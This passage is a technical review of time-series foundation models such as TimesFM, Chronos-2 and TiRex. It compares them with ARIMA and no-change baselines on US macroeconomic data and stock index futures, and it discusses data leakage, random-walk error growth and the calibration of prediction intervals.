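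Koyuncu and colleagues' best-known example is the rise in US inflation in 2021. From June of that year, BISTRO forecast more persistent high inflation than Moirai or the AR(1) did, and its December forecast was close to what happened. The training data included this episode, but Koyuncu and colleagues argue that BISTRO had not memorised the series, because its month-by-month forecasts did not reproduce it exactly. That is a fair argument against exact copying, but BISTRO had also trained on other countries' inflation in the same years and could have learned from them that such a rise tends to persist.

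### From January 2025 to June 2026

Real data from after the models were trained allow a cleaner test, and Ebrahim and colleagues ran one alongside their simulations. They used the 101 FRED-MD series that were complete from 1990 to June 2026. Every method received the 240 months up to December 2024 and forecast the next 18. The methods forecast raw levels, such as the number of people in work, whereas Carriero and colleagues, in both their studies, first converted trending series into changes or growth rates.

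On these monthly series, a MASE of 0.54 means the forecasts missed by about half of a typical year's movement. The last column covers only the final eight months of the forecast, from November 2025 onwards.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Scaled quantile loss | Coverage of 80% intervals | Mean MASE, last 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.241 | 91% | 0.722 |
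| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.229 | 86% | 0.746 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 88% | 0.756 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.572 | 0.455 | 0.262 | 91% | 0.774 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.582 | 0.505 | 0.238 | 89% | 0.776 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.245 | 80% | 0.808 |
| Theta | 0.602 | 0.479 | 0.270 | 84% | 0.833 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.242 | 84% | 0.857 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.608 | 0.404 | 0.254 | 85% | 0.833 |
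| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 | 0.381 | 91% | 1.145 |

ARIMA has the lowest mean error, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. In the tests, TimesFM-3 differs significantly only from seasonal naive, which it beats. On the median series, TimesFM-2.5 has a slightly lower error than ARIMA.

TiRex has the lowest quantile loss, and ARIMA, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 are almost level. ARIMA's 80% intervals were too wide, containing 91% of outcomes, while Chronos-2's contained almost exactly 80%. These figures cover a single 18-month period, and a recession in 2025 could have made every method's intervals look too narrow.

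#### The interest rates that raised TimesFM-3's average

TimesFM-3's mean of 0.607 is higher than its median of 0.426 because of a few series with very large errors. Ebrahim and colleagues report that on these series, such as short-term interest rates, TimesFM-3 forecast that a recent movement would continue much further than it did.

The Federal Reserve cut its policy rate by a full percentage point between September and December 2024, to a range of 4.25% to 4.5%, and did not cut again until September 2025. Continuing at the pace of late 2024 would have taken the rate to about zero by mid-2026. A forecast that extended only part of that decline would still have been badly wrong. Several short-term rates in the collection follow the policy rate closely, so the same error counts several times in the average.

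The steep fall in the forecast may reflect a pull towards the historical mean rather than simple extrapolation, because short-term rates were close to zero for much of the 20 years in the context. In the simulations, three foundation models made errors of this kind, forecasting a decline on a plateau. Testing a rate that had been rising from a low level would separate the two explanations, because the recent trend and the historical mean would point in different directions.

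#### How clean the test is

TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during the 18-month test period, so Ebrahim and colleagues also scored the last eight months separately. They state that every model in the test came out before those eight months. That is wrong for TimesFM-3, which came out after the full 18 months had ended, so the evidence that it had not trained on the outcomes is again Google's description of its training corpus.

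ARIMA still ranks first on those last eight months, and TimesFM-3 beats only seasonal naive. These months are also the furthest ahead in the forecast, at 11 to 18 steps, so the higher errors may have nothing to do with leakage.

The test removes leakage but does not reproduce the conditions of real-time forecasting. Ebrahim and colleagues used the August 2026 vintage, so the late-2024 figures in the context already included more than a year of revisions. All the methods received the same revised figures, but the earlier example shows that using revised figures does not affect every method equally. Every forecast also starts in the same month, so the 101 series share one set of economic events.

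Nobody appears to have tested these models more than eighteen months ahead on economic data from after their training. The MACROCAST and BISTRO tests stop at a year. A finance ministry that plans its budget four or five years ahead has only simulations to rely on, and in those ARIMA had the smaller worst-case error after two years.

### What past values leave out

*Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* (2026) argues that better training cannot solve this problem, because a model that uses only the history of a series cannot predict interventions or changes of regime. For example, if a government announces in October that it will raise sales tax in January, anyone who reads the news can expect prices to jump, but past inflation data contain no sign of the increase.

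Statistics can make this precise. Let $y$ be the future value, $x$ the past values of the series, and $z$ everything else that the forecaster could know at the time. The squared error of the best possible forecast from $x$ alone is

$$\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,z)\big]+\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[y\mid x,z]\mid x\big)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows both $x$ and $z$. The second is the uncertainty added by ignoring $z$. Pretraining can bring a model closer to the best forecast from $x$, but it cannot reduce either term.

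*Against Time Series Foundation Models* (shako, 2026), an essay whose author built interest-rate forecasts at the Federal Reserve and business forecasts at Amazon and Stripe, argues that time series contain much less structure to learn than text or images do. It points out that the best models on fev-bench reduce seasonal naive's error by only about a third, on series that people chose to collect partly because they were easy to forecast. The MACROCAST results are better evidence for this view, since its typical gain over an AR(1) a year ahead was 0.5%. The housing results count against it unless the larger models had memorised the slump in training, because those models found structure that the simple benchmark missed.

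#### Adding other series

An obvious remedy is to give the model data beyond the series' own past. *The Arrow of Time* notes that most time-series foundation models still ignore outside inputs, such as prices, temperature and fuel costs, and that this can greatly reduce accuracy when those inputs cause spikes or regime changes. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 now accept such inputs.

Using more series does not always improve macroeconomic forecasts, however. The BVAR in the MACROCAST test used the whole collection of US series but did worse than the AR(1) from three months onwards. Its error on employment was 14% lower than the AR(1)'s one month ahead, but 4% higher at 12 months. Estimating thousands of coefficients from a few hundred months of data introduces errors that can outweigh the value of the extra information. Chronos-2 avoids estimating new coefficients, but it barely used even a perfect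 leading indicator in the tests on simple generated series.

The future values of many useful inputs, such as the oil price, are also unknown, so Koyuncu and colleagues use BISTRO for scenarios as well as forecasts. They gave it paths for the oil price that were 3% lower, 3% higher and 9% higher than the actual one. BISTRO's inflation forecasts moved in the expected direction, and a rise in the oil price had a larger effect than an equal fall. Moirai's forecasts did not respond meaningfully. This shows that fine-tuning taught BISTRO to use the oil price, but the researchers do not compare its responses with a known correct answer.

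They also state that the scenarios reflect past associations, not causes. This matters for policy because, as Chen and Wang explain, a series may help to predict another without showing what would happen if someone deliberately changed it. For example, central banks often raise interest rates because they expect inflation, so a model could learn that higher rates come before higher inflation. That association might improve an ordinary forecast, but it would badly mislead a central bank that wanted to know what a rate rise would do.

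#### Fine-tuning on economic data

Fine-tuning can bring a model's forecasts closer to the best possible from its inputs, because the model learns how economic series usually behave. It does not add information missing from those inputs, such as a tax rise due next January.

How well fine-tuning works has so far depended on how much economic data the developers had. Carriero and colleagues fine-tuned TimesFM and the large Moirai once a year on the US series, changing only a small part of each network. This took about ten hours per model, and the forecasts were similar to the zero-shot ones or slightly better. When they let all of Moirai's weights change, it fitted the small dataset too closely and forecast badly. They also cite a study by Guerron-Quintana and co-authors in which fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short US sample made most of its forecasts worse.

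The two more successful projects both enlarged the training set, BISTRO with data from 63 economies and MACROCAST with thousands of alternative histories simulated from each data vintage. MACROCAST is the stronger evidence because it was trained only on data available at the time of each forecast. But Carriero and colleagues' main tables do not compare it with the same network without fine-tuning, so it is still unclear how much the economic simulations contribute beyond the general pretraining on synthetic series.

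## Stock indices and futures at horizons up to a year

In the MACROCAST test, no model reliably beat a simple autoregression on share prices. This is expected because if past prices showed that an index would rise next week, investors would buy now and push it up today. The last price is therefore close to the best available forecast. A sound model should match its accuracy and give prediction intervals of the right width. A model that does clearly worse is finding patterns in noise, and a large lead should be checked for leakage or luck.

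### How far a random walk strays

In a random walk, the price after $h$ steps is

$$P_{t+h}=P_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+2}+\dots+\varepsilon_{t+h},$$

where the steps $\varepsilon$ are independent and average zero. Past steps say nothing about future ones, so the best forecast at every horizon is the current price $P_t$. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* arrives at this no-change forecast from 4,006 daily changes in a series, which show no systematic correlation with the changes before them.

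The variances of independent steps add up, so if one step has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error after $h$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. Nau calls this the square-root-of-k rule in *Notes on the random walk model*. If an index has a daily standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation grows to about 16% over a trading year of 252 days. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, so it should widen from ±1.3% for tomorrow to about ±20% for a year ahead.

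Studies often report the average error over all steps up to the horizon. The average of $\sqrt{1}$ to $\sqrt{252}$ is 10.6, so a no-change forecast's average error over the year should be about 10.6 times its one-day error.

### SPY from one day to a year

Michael and colleagues tested six foundation models on Romanian traffic, Polish electricity load and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. For SPY, they used 8,324 daily closing prices from 1993 to 2025 and horizons from 1 to 252 days. The table compares how much Chronos-2's error grew between the shortest and longest horizons with the growth that the square-root rule predicts for a random walk.

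| Series | Horizons | Chronos-2's error | Growth | Growth on a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 10 seconds to 30 minutes | 17% to 28% | 1.6 times | 12.6 times |
| Polish load | 12 hours to 4 weeks | 3.9% to 6.4% | 1.6 times | 7.1 times |
| SPY | 1 day to 252 days | 0.82% to 8.64% | 10.5 times | 10.6 times |

On SPY, Chronos-2's error grew with the horizon almost exactly as the error of a no-change forecast would. Polish electricity load, by contrast, follows daily and weekly cycles, so a model that has learned them can forecast four weeks ahead almost as well as one day ahead.

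At a one-day horizon, TiRex had an error of 0.80%, against 0.79% for a random walk with drift, which adds an estimated trend to the last price. Over 252 days, the errors were 8.34% for TiRex, 8.64% for Chronos-2, 9.68% for ARIMA and 9.74% for the random walk with drift. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that foundation models become competitive at long horizons.

The drift baseline is weak at this horizon, however, because a trend estimated from a short history is unreliable. If the estimate comes from $T$ past changes, the standard deviation of the error is

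$$\sigma\sqrt{h\left(1+\frac{h}{T}\right)},$$

according to *Prediction intervals*, a section of a forecasting textbook. The foundation models received 312 days of history for the year-long forecasts. If the drift came from the same 312 days, it would raise the average error over the year by about 22%.

Michael and colleagues did not include a no-change forecast, but the square-root rule puts its error at roughly 8.4% (the one-day error of 0.79% times 10.6), about the same as TiRex's. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the index rises over the long run. Even so, much of TiRex's 14% lead over the drift baseline could come from that baseline's unreliable trend.

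The year-long test also has only about 31 separate windows, and the paper reports no significance test. SPY's price history has been public for decades, so a training corpus could contain it or other share indices from the same years. In the Paderborn experiment, training on such indices lowered the average error on the S&P 500 in early 2020. A small lead on SPY is therefore weak evidence of generalisation. The lack of a lead at the one-day horizon is more informative, because leakage could only have helped. Leakage is much less likely in the traffic and Polish data, which are recent.

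### Index futures in 2025 and 2026

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) used newer data and a no-change baseline, but tested much shorter horizons. The test covered returns over 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts whose prices closely follow those share indices.

The main comparison covered Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2.0 and TiRex. Each model received the last 400 one-minute prices unchanged, as returns, or as returns divided by recent volatility. A fourth input used a volume clock, which records a new value each time a fixed number of contracts has been traded. The main hypothesis was that one of the three transformed inputs would let the models beat the no-change forecast.

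A model counted as beating the no-change forecast only if its mean absolute error was at least 0.5% lower, with a 95% interval entirely below the no-change error. Upadhyay set these rules before looking at the blind period, which runs from January 2025 to May 2026 for the Nasdaq future and to April 2026 for the S&P future. The later hold-out covers 39 trading days in September and October 2026.

None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market beat a no-change forecast in the blind period. All were measurably worse, with 95% intervals entirely above the no-change error. The best was Chronos-2 on five-minute S&P returns, with an error 0.7% higher than the no-change forecast's. A test that allows for the number of combinations gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets. In the hold-out, which left out the volume clock, none of the 120 combinations beat the no-change forecast.

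Part of the blind period may fall before the training cutoffs of models released in 2025, but any leakage would have lowered their errors. The hold-out period came after every model's release.

#### The cost of forecasting noise

A model loses to no change if it forecasts movements that have nothing to do with the real ones. Suppose the actual returns are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the forecasts are independent of them with standard deviation $k\sigma$. The forecast errors then have standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so

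$$\frac{\text{model's mean absolute error}}{\text{no-change error}}=\sqrt{1+k^2}.$$

Compared with forecasting no change, a forecast that varies 20% as much as the returns raises the error by only 2%, but one that varies 1.5 times as much raises it by 80%. Upadhyay found that forecasts from Kronos-small, a model pretrained on more than 12 billion financial price records, varied by about 1.5 times as much as the returns. In the 2023–2024 development data, the model's error on the Nasdaq future was 1.72 times that of no change, close to the 1.80 expected for forecasts that vary this much. Fine-tuning on Nasdaq data raised the ratio to 1.99. A version that Upadhyay trained from scratch on the same data did much better, at 1.10, but its error was still larger than that of no change.

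The five main models also forecast movements in data with no directional pattern. When Upadhyay randomised the signs of the one-minute returns, the forecasts stayed about as large as on the real data.

Using returns as inputs reduced the error in some combinations, mostly at five minutes, but mainly because the forecasts shrank towards zero, which is the no-change forecast, rather than because the models became more skilful. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, had errors between 0.994 and 1.002 times that of no change on the same transformed inputs, and no foundation model improved on it. Using the volume clock made the errors much larger. The largest, from TiRex at 120 minutes, was 139 times that of no change, but Upadhyay attributes this to how the test converted trading volume back into minutes, which required very long forecasts.

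#### How firm the registration is

Upadhyay calls the study preregistered, but the only record is a set of time-stamped file hashes on a local machine, not an entry in a third-party registry. Earlier versions of the plan no longer exist, so outsiders cannot check their hashes. Before Upadhyay froze the plan, the data scripts had also printed the mean and spread of returns for the blind period and the hold-out. The hold-out prices date from before the plan, although Upadhyay did not open them for this study until after scoring the blind period.

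Readers therefore have to trust the stated order of events, whereas anyone can check the timestamp of the Nordic carbon-intensity test. This would be a bigger problem if the result were positive, because a researcher free to change the rules could easily find one apparent winner among 160 combinations. The same researcher would be very unlikely to make all 160 lose to such a simple baseline by accident.

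### Scores that suggest skill

The same forecasts score very well on some other measures, such as the correlation between forecast and actual price levels, which exceeded 0.9996 for every model. The no-change forecast scored higher still, at 0.99991 for the Nasdaq future over 30 minutes. Prices move so little in 30 minutes that any forecast close to the current price will correlate almost perfectly with the actual one.

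Ranking forecasts within each day is misleading. For each day, Upadhyay correlated the ranks of forecasts made at different times with the ranks of the actual returns, then averaged the correlations over days. Kronos-small scored +0.188 at the 30-minute horizon, which would be impressive for a market forecast. When Upadhyay pooled all the days, its rank correlation was −0.032.

The within-day score rewards any rule that expects prices to return to their recent average, even on a random walk. Take two forecasts in one day, and let the rule's forecast be minus the current price, so that a higher price means a lower forecast. Let $e_2$ be the price change after the first forecast and $e_3$ the change after the second. The first forecast exceeds the second by $e_2$, and the first return exceeds the second by $e_2-e_3$. The expected covariance within the day is

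$$\operatorname{E}\left[\frac{e_2(e_2-e_3)}{4}\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{4},$$

which is positive although neither change was predictable. If the price rises after the first forecast, the rise makes that forecast's return high and also makes the second forecast lower. The ranking then seems correct because the daily average includes a price that nobody knew at the time of the first forecast. With $n$ forecasts a day, the expected covariance is $\sigma^2(n-1)/(2n)$.

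On real Nasdaq data, a rule that forecasts that the price will revert to its average over the last 400 minutes scored +0.348 at a 30-minute horizon, well above Kronos-small. When Upadhyay randomised the signs of the returns, the rule still scored +0.331 on average. About 95% of its apparent skill therefore does not depend on the direction of returns being predictable.

#### Volatility and daily direction

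One foundation model, Moirai-2.0, did pass a registered test on volatility. Given returns divided by recent volatility, it forecast the size of five-minute moves better than HAR, a standard regression on past volatility. Its loss was 2.9% lower on the Nasdaq future and 1.9% lower on the S&P future. But the input already contained a volatility estimate, an average of past squared returns weighted towards recent ones. That estimate alone beat HAR by 4.5% and 3.2%, so Moirai had made it slightly worse. No model beat HAR in the hold-out.

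Upadhyay also tested forecasts of the next day's return. In the blind period, Kronos-small's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.116 with Nasdaq returns, with a p-value of 0.015. Trading on them would have earned $4,682, less than the $13,587 from always betting on a rise. The correlation disappeared in the daily hold-out. In the S&P hold-out, the correlation was 0.228 and the trading profit was above the random benchmark. Upadhyay does not claim this result as a success, because it was a secondary test and one of four. With a p-value of 0.004, it is worth testing on new data, but a real signal would probably also appear in the Nasdaq, which usually moves with the S&P.

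### How large a signal the futures test could find

The forecasts could still contain useful information even though they lost to the no-change forecast. To find out what the detection test could pick up, Upadhyay planted a signal in real return data by making each one-minute return more likely to have the same sign as the one before. When the sign repeated less than about 60% of the time, even a forecaster given the rule rarely passed the test.

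When signs repeated 80% of the time, the foundation models did find part of the signal over five minutes. They improved on a no-change forecast by roughly a third to a half as much as the forecaster that knew the rule. Over 30 minutes, the errors of Chronos-2 and TiRex were 7% to 12% larger than those of the no-change forecast, while those of the forecaster that knew the rule were still about 1% smaller. Real markets are very unlikely to contain such a strong pattern, so this tests the models' ability rather than their prospects in trading.

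Upadhyay also estimated the profit from trading on every forecast in the blind period. In 60% of the Nasdaq combinations, the upper end of the 95% interval for that profit was above the trading cost, so a profitable signal can't be ruled out. However, the unadjusted forecasts were less accurate than a forecast of no change.

### Whether the intervals are honest

A model's prediction intervals can be well calibrated even when its central forecasts are no more accurate than a forecast of no change. In the futures test, Moirai-2.0's 80% intervals contained about 81% of five-minute returns in both markets when it received the volatility-scaled input, but its central forecasts were less accurate than a no-change forecast on the same data.

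Michael and colleagues found that, given about two years of SPY history, TiRex's 80% intervals contained between 79% and 81% of outcomes five days ahead. Intervals from Sundial and a small neural network trained for the task contained less than 30%. TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 deteriorated in a similar way as the horizon grew, while TiRex and Chronos-2 held up best.

Some models' intervals also contained too few outcomes on the periodic series, so unpredictable prices are not the only cause. When forecasting traffic half an hour ahead, Moirai-2.0's 80% intervals contained only about 24% of outcomes and TimesFM's contained even fewer, although both models had been almost perfectly calibrated at ten seconds. Coverage for Toto, whose output allows for extreme values, stayed within seven percentage points of 80%. On Polish load, TiRex's coverage stayed within four points of 80% in every test.

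#### Why long forecasts become overconfident

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this loss of calibration on six non-financial datasets in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measured how often outcomes fell below each forecast percentile from the 10th to the 90th, and averaged the gaps between those frequencies and the stated levels. If 25% of outcomes fall below the forecast 10th percentile, for example, the gap at that level is 15 percentage points.

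Over 64 steps, the five foundation models had average gaps of about 1 to 8 points on every dataset except monthly patent counts, where all the methods did badly. ARIMA's gaps on the other five datasets were 13 to 20 points, because its intervals were too wide. The foundation models' calibration generally worsened at longer horizons. Over 256 steps, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 were overconfident when they needed several passes to produce a forecast.

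A random walk shows how this can happen. Suppose a model forecasts 64 days at a time, then adds its central forecasts to the context as if they were real prices. The width of its interval for day 65 should be proportional to $\sqrt{65}$, but because the model treats its day-64 forecast as the actual price, it gives an interval suited to a single day. That interval is about an eighth of the correct width, so an 80% interval would contain only about 13% of outcomes. Coverage would recover to about 64% by day 128, then fall again at the start of the next pass.

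Carrying several possible paths forward and forecasting more steps in each pass both reduce the error. When Adler and colleagues tried both, the models were still overconfident, though less so. TiRex and another model, YingLong, can forecast the whole period without using their own forecasts as inputs, and they tended to be better calibrated.

This is a more likely explanation for the SPY results than the one Michael and colleagues give for Chronos-2. They credit its reliable intervals partly to sorting values into bins, but only the original Chronos did that. Chronos-2 outputs quantiles directly, as do TiRex, TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 (*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, 2026). The type of output therefore cannot explain why Chronos-2 and TiRex kept their coverage while TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 lost it.

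That study also found larger errors at longer horizons, across 14 models and the 21 GIFT-Eval datasets with tasks of all three lengths. The average gap rose from 5.6 points on short tasks to 9.7 on long ones. The gap at the worst single step was larger, rising from 13 to 30 points, because in the average, steps with intervals that are too wide partly cancel steps with intervals that are too narrow. Coverage also fell with horizon in the 48-step simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, from 79% in the first year to 76% in the last two years for TimesFM-3, and from 76% to 72% for ARIMA, a classical method.

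#### Correcting the intervals

Users can correct some of this miscalibration without retraining the model. If outcomes have exceeded the forecast 90th percentile too often, users can take a higher percentile instead. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports that corrections learned from the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the average calibration gap on later ones by 37%. On daily traffic in Seattle, such a correction raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

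A single correction for all horizons cannot fix intervals that are too wide at one week and too narrow at one year, and learning a separate correction for each horizon takes more data. The study required at least 50 past forecasts per dataset. SPY's 32 years of prices provide only 31 non-overlapping year-long tests, so setting aside a fifth of them to learn the correction would provide only six.
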